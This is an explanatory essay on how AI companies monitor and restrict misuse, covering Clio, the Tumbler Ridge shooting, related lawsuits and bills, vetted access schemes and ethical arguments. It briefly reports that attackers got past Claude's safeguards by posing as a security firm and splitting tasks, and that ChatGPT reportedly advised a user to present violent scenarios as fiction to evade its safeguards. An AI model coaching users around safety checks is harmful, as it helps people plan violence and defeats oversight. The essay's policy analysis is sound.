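Anthropic also wanted to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their chats, and in December 2024 it described a system for this called Clio. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few different users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone. An analyst sees a heading such as "help with spreadsheet formulas" and a count. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

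Clio has also revealed mistakes by the misuse classifiers, which had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and Dungeons & Dragons games. It has uncovered networks of accounts producing spam, which nobody would have noticed by looking at a single account.

Clio is much worse at finding a lone attacker, because it discards small groups to protect privacy, which would also hide a person asking for something nobody else wants. If a group looks like a breach of the rules, authorised safety staff at Anthropic can still trace it back to individual accounts. Clio's privacy protection is supported by tests but not by a mathematical guarantee. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a similar system, Urania, that does offer a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to the grouping so that one person's chats can hardly affect the result, which would make a lone attacker even harder to find.

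### What has monitoring caught?

The best-known misuse Anthropic has detected is an espionage campaign that it noticed in September 2025, disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

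The case shows why companies look for patterns across an account as well as scoring individual messages. But Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded, which would be too late if the threat were a weapon that had to work only once. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its claims.

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed a case closer to the fear about the harm individuals could cause. A criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT as a diary of a campaign to intimidate the Chinese government's critics abroad.

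These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches hackers, fraudsters and propagandists, but they provide almost no evidence that it has stopped an individual from killing large numbers of people. Companies decide which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to advertise their vigilance and to keep quiet about how criminals use their products. Outsiders learned about the most notorious miss from journalists. Companies also rarely reveal how many alerts their staff reviewed or how many were mistaken, and they can't count the offenders they missed.

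### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

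OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company's misuse-detection systems had flagged the account in June 2025. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, an injured 12-year-old girl, allege that the software flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026). Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered going to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so.

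OpenAI's threshold for telling the police required a credible and imminent risk. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, OpenAI also argued that too much enforcement could harm young people, for instance if police turned up at their door unannounced. That is a real danger, especially for a teenager in a mental health crisis. But OpenAI judged the account alarming enough to ban, and banning it did not alert anyone who could help the user or keep her away from guns.

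She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting. Lawyers also allege that the company sent banned users instructions for getting back in after 30 days, according to *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If that is true, OpenAI treated a possible murder plot much like an ordinary breach of its rules.

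The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who decided not to tell the RCMP. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended reporting it, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled the team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Chris Lehane, who runs that department, had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence it.

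OpenAI soon changed its rules. It wrote to Canadian ministers that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today, according to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* by the cybersecurity specialist Bruno (2026). The company told Engadget that it had improved how it assesses threats and detects banned users who return, and how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress (*Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

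We don't know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The RCMP already knew about Van Rootselaar. Officers had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once taken guns from the house and later returned them to their owner, so one more report might have changed nothing. But detailed conversations about shooting people are a different kind of evidence from a call about someone's mental health, and the police would have had eight months to act on the report, so it might have mattered a great deal.

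Imminence is a poor test for this kind of case because most lone attackers plan ahead. Someone who describes a shooting he intends to carry out next winter may be more dangerous than someone who makes an angry threat about tonight. The test does keep the number of referrals small, though. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because reporting one account would have meant reporting thousands of others. If so, thousands of people were writing similar things, and presumably almost none of them have shot anyone.

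### Intent or capability?

When an AI company reports a user for describing a murder he is planning, it acts on evidence of intent, but it found that evidence only by scanning all its users. If it justifies the scanning by saying that its model could help someone make a virus or break into a power station, that justification is based on capability.

Companies scan for more than this justification covers. It supports a classifier that looks for dangerous biology, since a good answer might supply skill that the user lacks. It gives much weaker support to scanning for plans to shoot people, because an attacker with a gun needs little help from a chatbot. The argument that scanning is inexpensive and could save lives would also support scanning every telephone call for murder plots, which few people would accept.

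Unlike telephones, chatbots answer their users. In September 2026, Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get round its safeguards, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a reason to check ChatGPT's answers, even if they added little to her ability to kill. A company can block such answers without reporting anyone. Reporting her would still have required evidence of her intentions.

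### What courts and governments have done

The parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). Seven more families sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia has also sued, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

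OpenAI first argued that the California cases belonged in Canada, where the police, the school and the mental health services are. British Columbia answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument concerns what ChatGPT told the shooter, and it is harder to see how it answers the complaint that OpenAI should have called the police. No court has yet decided whether the company is liable.

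On 3 December the judge ordered the public release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI used personal information in its dealings with the shooter, and the company is challenging an order for documents in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

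Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. Under the bill, if a user says he intends to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to a crisis service where a person is available. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the bill relies on public disclosure and doesn't require companies to report such users. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they use it. The legal network GALA notes that a new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police.

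Publishing the number of referrals would be better than the present secrecy, but the regulator couldn't judge from the number alone whether the threshold is right, because the referrals might concern real plots or just bad jokes. It would also need to know what the police found when they followed up, which the companies often don't know themselves.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, by contrast, argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that vague duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, will lead companies to watch more conversations and hand more of them to the police. That seems likely, since a company will rarely be penalized for reporting too many people but may face dozens of lawsuits if it misses a killer. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 1 December, when the responsible minister said he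 was open to reasonable amendments, according to Head Topics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026).

### What American law allows and requires

The largest chatbot companies are American, and the main law on what they may tell the police is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents of those messages. A company may disclose them, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it to tell a government body without delay. This exception may be one reason for OpenAI's test of imminence, which resembles it.

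The Act defines a government body as an American one, so a company that wanted to use the exception to warn the RCMP might have to go through the FBI. If the police approach the company first, they generally need a warrant to read someone's messages, so they must convince a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In an emergency, they can ask the company to disclose the messages voluntarily.

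Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage, and it may not cover chatbots. In the December ruling on the chat logs, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, CityNews reports. She was deciding only whether to keep court documents secret, so the question is still open. If the Act doesn't apply, companies are freer to report their users than they have assumed, and users have less protection. Users would rely mostly on the Constitution, which restrains the police but not the company, and on a privacy policy the company can rewrite.

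American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they find it, but they don't have to look for it. OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the state, and defendants could then challenge the searches under the Fourth Amendment. A law that forced AI companies to scan every conversation for threats would raise the same problem. Requiring them to report only the threats they find might avoid it.

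Federal law doesn't appear to impose a similar duty to report threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that governments should require such reporting instead of letting the companies regulate themselves. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly, though it's unclear how far this applies to private chats with an AI model.

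The argument for a duty to report is that, without one, companies privately weigh their own reputation against other people's lives. One objection is that it would expose many innocent people. Bruno, who supports Bill C-34, thinks that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that reporting to the police is a last resort, and that focusing on it distracts from earlier choices about how a chatbot behaves. A duty limited to credible threats that a human reviewer has confirmed would address much of this criticism. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's reviewers had already confirmed such a threat in Van Rootselaar's case.

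### The therapist's duty to protect

American courts faced a similar question about therapists 50 years ago. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

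In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist concludes, or a competent therapist would have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

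The families' lawyers can point out that OpenAI, like the psychologist, knew of a danger that other people didn't. But a therapist has met the patient, has trained for years to judge such threats and can ask him what he meant. A reviewer at an AI company sees text from someone who may be writing a novel. A therapist also learns of the threat because the patient chose to confide in him, whereas the company scans everybody's conversations. If courts made companies liable for what they know, companies might switch off their classifiers to reduce their liability. A duty to report would therefore have to come with some minimum standard of monitoring.

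The duty to warn may not have worked well even for therapists. In a 2014 comparison of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients stopped confiding in therapists, or that therapists avoided dangerous patients. The states differed in many other ways, so his estimate is suggestive at most. Telling the police may also achieve nothing, as in the Tarasoff case, where the campus police detained Poddar and then released him.

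### When the alarm is wrong

There doesn't yet seem to be a well-documented case of an AI company reporting an innocent chatbot user to the police for planning violence. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because neither the company nor the police would normally announce such a mistake, and the user may not want anyone to know. The better-documented cases involve other kinds of software.

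Many American schools use a program called Gaggle to scan what pupils type on school accounts and devices. In 2025 it alerted police in Florida that a 13-year-old had asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. The boy said he was only trolling a friend who had annoyed him, but the police arrested him. An Associated Press investigation found that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was strip-searched and spent a night in jail after software flagged her joke about killing people. It also found that staff in one Kansas school district had dismissed almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts as harmless.

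An innocent person can also remain locked out of his account after the police have cleared him. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails, contacts and photographs. Google had trusted its own judgment over that of the detectives who investigated the case. A company that reports users to the police could at least promise to reconsider closing their accounts when the police find nothing wrong.

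## Should the strongest AI tools be limited to vetted people?

Under vetted access, an AI company checks who users are and what they want to do, and gives its model's riskier abilities only to those who pass. This happens before they get the tool, whereas a company that reports a user to the police has already given him access. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded such schemes during 2026, mainly for hacking and biology.

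### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which will look for flaws in software. If a user asks for an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in), the safeguards pass the request to one of Anthropic's less powerful Opus models. Vetted users get Mythos, which answers more of these requests itself.

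Vetting suits this kind of work because the text of a request is often not enough to tell whether it is legitimate. A penetration tester, whom a bank pays to break into its network and report how he did it, types much the same things as a criminal hacker. The bank has agreed to the tester's break-in, but a misuse classifier has no access to the contract. Finding out who the user is and whom he works for supplies some of the missing evidence.

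In April, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said at the time that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations had access by June. The tightest restrictions lasted about six months. By October, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply to use Mythos 5.1, a more capable successor, for defensive work.

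### Who can apply, and for what

By early December, OpenAI had two levels of access for security work, under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three.

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and, for individuals, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work, though generally not on the strongest models |
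| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its intended use | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and a specialised hacking model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, and checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing, and strict security controls | Authorised break-ins and writing exploits |
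| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | A detailed review together with the US government | Tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

OpenAI requires the physical key because anyone who steals a vetted account also gets its permissions. Individuals must also show a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI limits its newest specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Red organisations that get further approval.

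For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a company's own testers to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. At every level of access, Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also generally keeps users' conversations to look for misuse.

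Most of these checks establish identity, competence or need. Anthropic leaves judging character largely to employers, who must attest that they run background checks on their red teams. A qualified tester who meant to commit a crime would probably pass, just as the anthrax researcher Ivins passed his security clearance. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the measures to prevent all misuse. But vetted users have given their names, so the schemes also work a little like Mill's poison register, and are just as weak against someone who doesn't care about being caught.

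### Biology

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for what it called "qualified customers". Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among them. By late November it had become a family of models with two levels of access, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. The lower level, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. The higher level, Research, gives a limited set of organisations newer models for frontier work. Organisations with a business agreement and laboratories at American universities can apply.

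OpenAI has a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a vaccine company would find it easier to qualify than a marketing firm. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct and about a named person who watches for insider threats. Those questions address the Ivins problem better than a test of scientific skill does, although OpenAI has to rely on the organisation's answers. Approval also has limits. In its earlier programme for life scientists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI still blocked answers associated with making weapons.

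Anthropic moved more slowly. In September its safeguards still sent professional biology questions from Fable to the Opus models. The company had worked with the US government to develop a verification programme for life scientists. It had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more.

A biologist who works alone has no obvious way to join OpenAI's schemes. That is partly sensible, because an institution has safety officers and colleagues who may notice something wrong. But much modern biology consists of analysing public data on a computer, which doesn't require an institution.

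### After a refusal

If Anthropic rejects an application for cyber access, the applicant can keep using its general models and apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI may offer an individual another attempt at verification. If the person remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or say which checks it was based on. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI tells applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and contact support if they are unclear.

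None of these published procedures includes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Even after approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI may suspend biology access without a refund.

### Checking who rents the computers

AI companies can vet people only for their own models. Governments could instead work through the cloud providers that rent out the computers used to train and run AI. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in 2023, modeling it on banks' know-your-customer checks. In the scheme that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes, providers would identify their large customers, count the chip-hours each one uses, and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. They wouldn't need to look at anyone's data or code.

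The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so they kept their legal basis, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

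*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs. It would combine customer checks, a register of chips, and hardware that stops working after a set amount of computation. Ansari thinks providers could introduce customer checks fairly soon, but cites an estimate that metering inside chips would take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

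A customer refused by one provider could also get round the checks by dividing the work among several others, perhaps in different countries. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and was 95% accurate in one set of tests. But Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing.

### Why these thresholds miss individuals

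The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so one chip would need about 800 years to reach the threshold. Reaching it within months would take thousands of chips, which only a company or a government is likely to rent.

Using a model takes very little computation by comparison. Each token, or fragment of a word, requires about two calculations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10^17 calculations to produce a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, which is one 50-millionth of the EU threshold. Regulators couldn't solve this by lowering the threshold to that level, because a good gaming computer can do that many calculations in under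 an hour.

A government can use a training threshold to learn who is building a powerful model, but it learns almost nothing about a person who uses one to plan an attack. If he rents a server to run somebody else's model, he looks like any small business renting a server.

Thresholds are also becoming a worse guide to which models are powerful, and a model that was harmless when a regulator measured it may become harmful later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can gain abilities after training, when users give it more computing time for each answer or connect it to better tools. In one case they cite, such a technique let a small version of the Chinese model Qwen perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

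### The open-weight objection

All these checks depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there may be no such company, and the developer can't take back the copy if the user turns out to be dangerous. Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted model does, vetting still burdens honest customers but stops only those criminals who don't know about the open model or don't want the trouble of using it.

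Vetted access is therefore useful only while closed models are ahead, and they aren't far ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These are estimates from tests, and the gap may be different for a particular dangerous skill. It could also shrink. Goemans and colleagues note that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which they consider generally superior, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Competitors can also copy a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on answers collected through thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks may help protect the lead, since a thousand passports are much harder to obtain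 than a thousand email addresses.

Defenders of vetting can say that running a large open-weight model still takes some skill and typically a server with about eight specialised chips. These requirements would stop some impulsive people. But anyone can rent such a server for a few tens of dollars an hour, and the attackers who matter most for this argument are willing to plan for months.

### What can defenders do in four months?

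A four-month restriction only delays the danger by four months unless defenders use the time. Its lasting value is the work they finish before attackers catch up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that vetted defenders use it to repair 1,000 a month. When an equally good open-weight model appears four months later, they have repaired 4,000. But a repair protects nobody until people install it. If that takes three months, only the first month's repairs are in place when attackers get the open-weight model:

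Flaws closed in time = repairs per month × (months of lead − months to install)

With a four-month lead, this is 1,000 × (4 − 3), or 1,000 flaws. With a seven-month lead, it is 4,000. The estimates from Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute therefore allow a fourfold difference in how many flaws vetting helps close. If people installed repairs in six weeks instead of three months, the four-month lead would close 2,500 flaws without longer restrictions.

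When the open-weight model catches up, vetted defenders may already have the next closed model, which they can use to look for whatever the open-weight model would find. In computer security, this could give defenders a permanent advantage, provided that they keep looking and closed models stay ahead.

Biology is less promising. Western countries approved the first COVID-19 vaccines for general use about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer. No group of vetted scientists can immunize eight billion people in four months, let alone against a virus they haven't seen. OpenAI is trying to use the time anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. These would also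 help against natural epidemics, but most will take years to build and distribute.

The main reason for vetting in biology is therefore to keep attackers from getting help, and that benefit ends when open-weight models can give the same help. But vetting burdens the public less in biology than in software testing, since far more people want to test software than need detailed advice on handling a dangerous virus.

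### Who is left out?

Supporters argue that vetting at least lets defenders start before criminals do. A company that had to treat all its customers alike could give a model that writes exploits to everyone or to no one. If it gave the model to everyone, criminals would get it on the same day as hospitals. If it gave the model to no one, defenders would have to wait for an open-weight version, which criminals would get at the same time.

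This also makes Anthropic's first choice of partners easier to defend than it looks. An engineer at Microsoft or Apple who fixes a flaw can protect hundreds of millions of people, so if only 50 organisations can have a tool for a few months, those companies are sensible picks. But volunteers write much of the software these companies depend on. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic later promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

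Critics object that the schemes favour large institutions, and the rules for offensive work support this objection. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic limits its two higher levels to organisations. An independent researcher can use Mythos to check whether a flaw is real, but writing a working exploit falls under Red Team Access. Researchers often use such exploits to persuade a reluctant company that a flaw is serious. The objection is weaker for defensive work, where Anthropic lets individuals apply and aims to answer within two days.

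Researchers outside the United States have a stronger complaint. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to include others. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only American universities, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. The US government can also intervene directly. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a US government order, according to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations when the government lifted its restrictions.

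Anthropic explained in October that it considers whether someone might divert a tool or a government might compel an organisation to hand over access. Those fears are reasonable, and Anthropic doesn't simply favour the powerful, since it is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. But a hospital in Kenya will face the same attackers as one in Ohio. Both may use Windows, in which case both benefit when Microsoft repairs it. If nobody with access examines the software that only Kenyan hospitals use, its flaws will still be there when the open-weight models arrive.

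### Companies as licensing bodies

These companies license people under rules that are at least partly public. Anthropic, for example, lists in some detail the certificates and documents it accepts. The system is weaker at dealing with cases where a company applies its rules badly.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complains that OpenAI rejected him even though his identity check had succeeded. He says that Anthropic approved him instantly, and that OpenAI's support staff told him they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason, but neither he nor anyone else can find out. OpenAI has separately admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access and make them apply again.

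When a state refuses someone a licence, that person can usually demand reasons and appeal to a court. A private company could turn down a researcher because he published embarrassing flaws in its products or worked for a competitor. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but a rejected applicant would find it very hard to prove.

The companies' best answer is that they can act faster than a government. Anthropic went from one level of cyber access to three in October and had added a newer Mythos model by December. The Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule in January 2024, and several generations of models have come out since. When open-weight models are four months behind, a public licensing office that took a year to write its rules would be restricting capabilities that anyone could already get.

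But a government can protect applicants without deciding who gets access. It could require a company to give written reasons within a fixed time, let applicants appeal to an independent reviewer, and publish how many people it rejects and from which countries. The company could still approve people as quickly as it does now. These protections matter most at Anthropic's highest level, where the US government already takes part in the reviews. An organisation that officials helped reject should have at least the rights of someone refused a gun permit.

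## Does watching the innocent wrong or endanger them?

Even a monitoring scheme that never leaked a conversation, led the police to the wrong person or came under a tyrant's control would burden millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Some critics think this is unjust in itself. Others might accept the burden if they trusted whoever imposed it, but they fear that the watchers could become more dangerous than the people they watch.

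### The presumption of innocence

The presumption of innocence requires the prosecution in a criminal trial to prove the defendant's guilt. Strictly speaking, it limits only punishment. An airport that X-rays a passenger's bag isn't convicting him of anything, and neither is a sheriff who refuses someone a gun permit. Defenders of monitoring can therefore say that the presumption doesn't apply.

But the reasons for the rule also apply outside the courtroom. Police in England and Wales used to keep the DNA profile and fingerprints of almost anyone they had arrested, with no time limit. A boy acquitted of attempted robbery and a man whose case prosecutors had dropped challenged this, and in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for them. The court relied on the right to privacy, but it was also troubled that the police were treating unconvicted people like criminals. One could make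 a milder version of this complaint about an AI company that keeps a harmless conversation for two years because a classifier flagged it.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that preventing harm is one of the state's basic duties. But they think the state must also treat people as responsible agents, who can decide against a crime even when they have the means to commit it. The state should therefore presume that people are harmless as well as innocent. They want coercive preventive measures to be necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive that would work, with strong legal protections for anyone who faces a serious loss of liberty.

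A capability-based rule can't overcome the presumption of harmlessness, because it is based on no evidence about the person it burdens. Ashworth and Zedner's principles still allow light burdens such as an identity check. They would allow Bostrom's panopticon only if nothing milder could prevent the disaster. They also favour blocking a dangerous answer over reporting the user who asked for it, when blocking is enough.

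### Nozick's compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted the state to do little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. But in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he accepts that the state may sometimes stop people from doing things that would probably harm nobody.

Nozick's difficulty is that almost everything people do carries some small risk to others. If the law forbade every risky act, people could do almost nothing. If it allowed every risky act as long as people paid for any damage they caused, they could play Russian roulette on strangers. Compensation wouldn't help the dead, and everyone else would live in fear even if they expected to be compensated.

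Nozick argues that society may forbid some risky acts but must compensate the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive might have driven all his life without an accident. He gives up driving for other people's safety, so they should help with the extra cost of getting around, such as taxi fares. Nozick limits compensation to bans on activities that people generally do, that matter in their lives, and that they can't give up without serious disadvantage, so someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers would get none.

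In chapter 6, Nozick applies the principle to people who seem likely to commit violent crimes. If the public wants to confine them before they have done anything, it may have to provide a fenced area with resort hotels and recreational facilities.

Suppose an AI company refuses to give a freelance security tester the version of its model that writes exploits. In the first month hardly anyone has the model, so the refusal puts him at little disadvantage, and by Nozick's principle the company owes him little. Once all his competitors use it and clients expect the results it produces, he is more like the man with epilepsy in a city built for cars. The company might then owe him some money, or free use of the model in a supervised laboratory. A man forbidden to keep smallpox at home would be owed nothing, because keeping smallpox isn't part of ordinary life.

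Compensation is also a way to test whether a restriction is worth having. If refusals cost 10,000 testers $5,000 a year each, compensating them would cost $50 million a year. If the public wouldn't pay that much to reduce the danger, it has no good reason to make the testers pay it. AI companies don't appear to compensate the applicants they refuse.

The principle is less useful for universal surveillance, because the same people would pay and receive the compensation. But it applies to false positives. When an innocent person loses his account or has the police at his door, he bears a large burden for everyone else's safety. If such mistakes are as rare as companies claim, compensating the people affected would be cheap.

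### LaFollette's case for licensing

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette thinks that someone who is refused a licence often has no grounds for complaint. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), he argues that society may require a licence for an activity if it can harm other people, doing it safely takes competence, and a reasonably reliable test of that competence exists. Driving and medicine meet these conditions, and LaFollette argues, much more controversially, that raising children does too.

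A would-be surgeon who fails her exams is barred from practising, although she has harmed nobody. Examiners have surely failed some people who would have been good surgeons, yet hardly anyone thinks the exams are unjust. The exams are a good counterexample to the claim that society may never restrict people before they do harm.

But LaFollette's case depends on the test, and a test that is good enough for screening parents may be useless for finding future mass murderers, who are probably much rarer. He wanted to identify people who would seriously mistreat children, and American authorities confirm abuse or neglect of roughly one child in 130 each year. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder, a test with the same error rates would produce thousands of times as many false alarms for each dangerous person it found.

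LaFollette's later article *Gun Control* (2000) distinguishes guns from cars. Both kill people, but he calls guns inherently dangerous because their purpose is to cause or threaten harm. That distinction makes a dangerous virus a better candidate for licensing than a chatbot that millions of people use for homework and recipes.

### Do people censor themselves?

Licensing burdens people who apply, while monitoring can also burden people who stop reading or asking about a subject because they fear being watched. The US Supreme Court called such fears too speculative when it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance in 2013.

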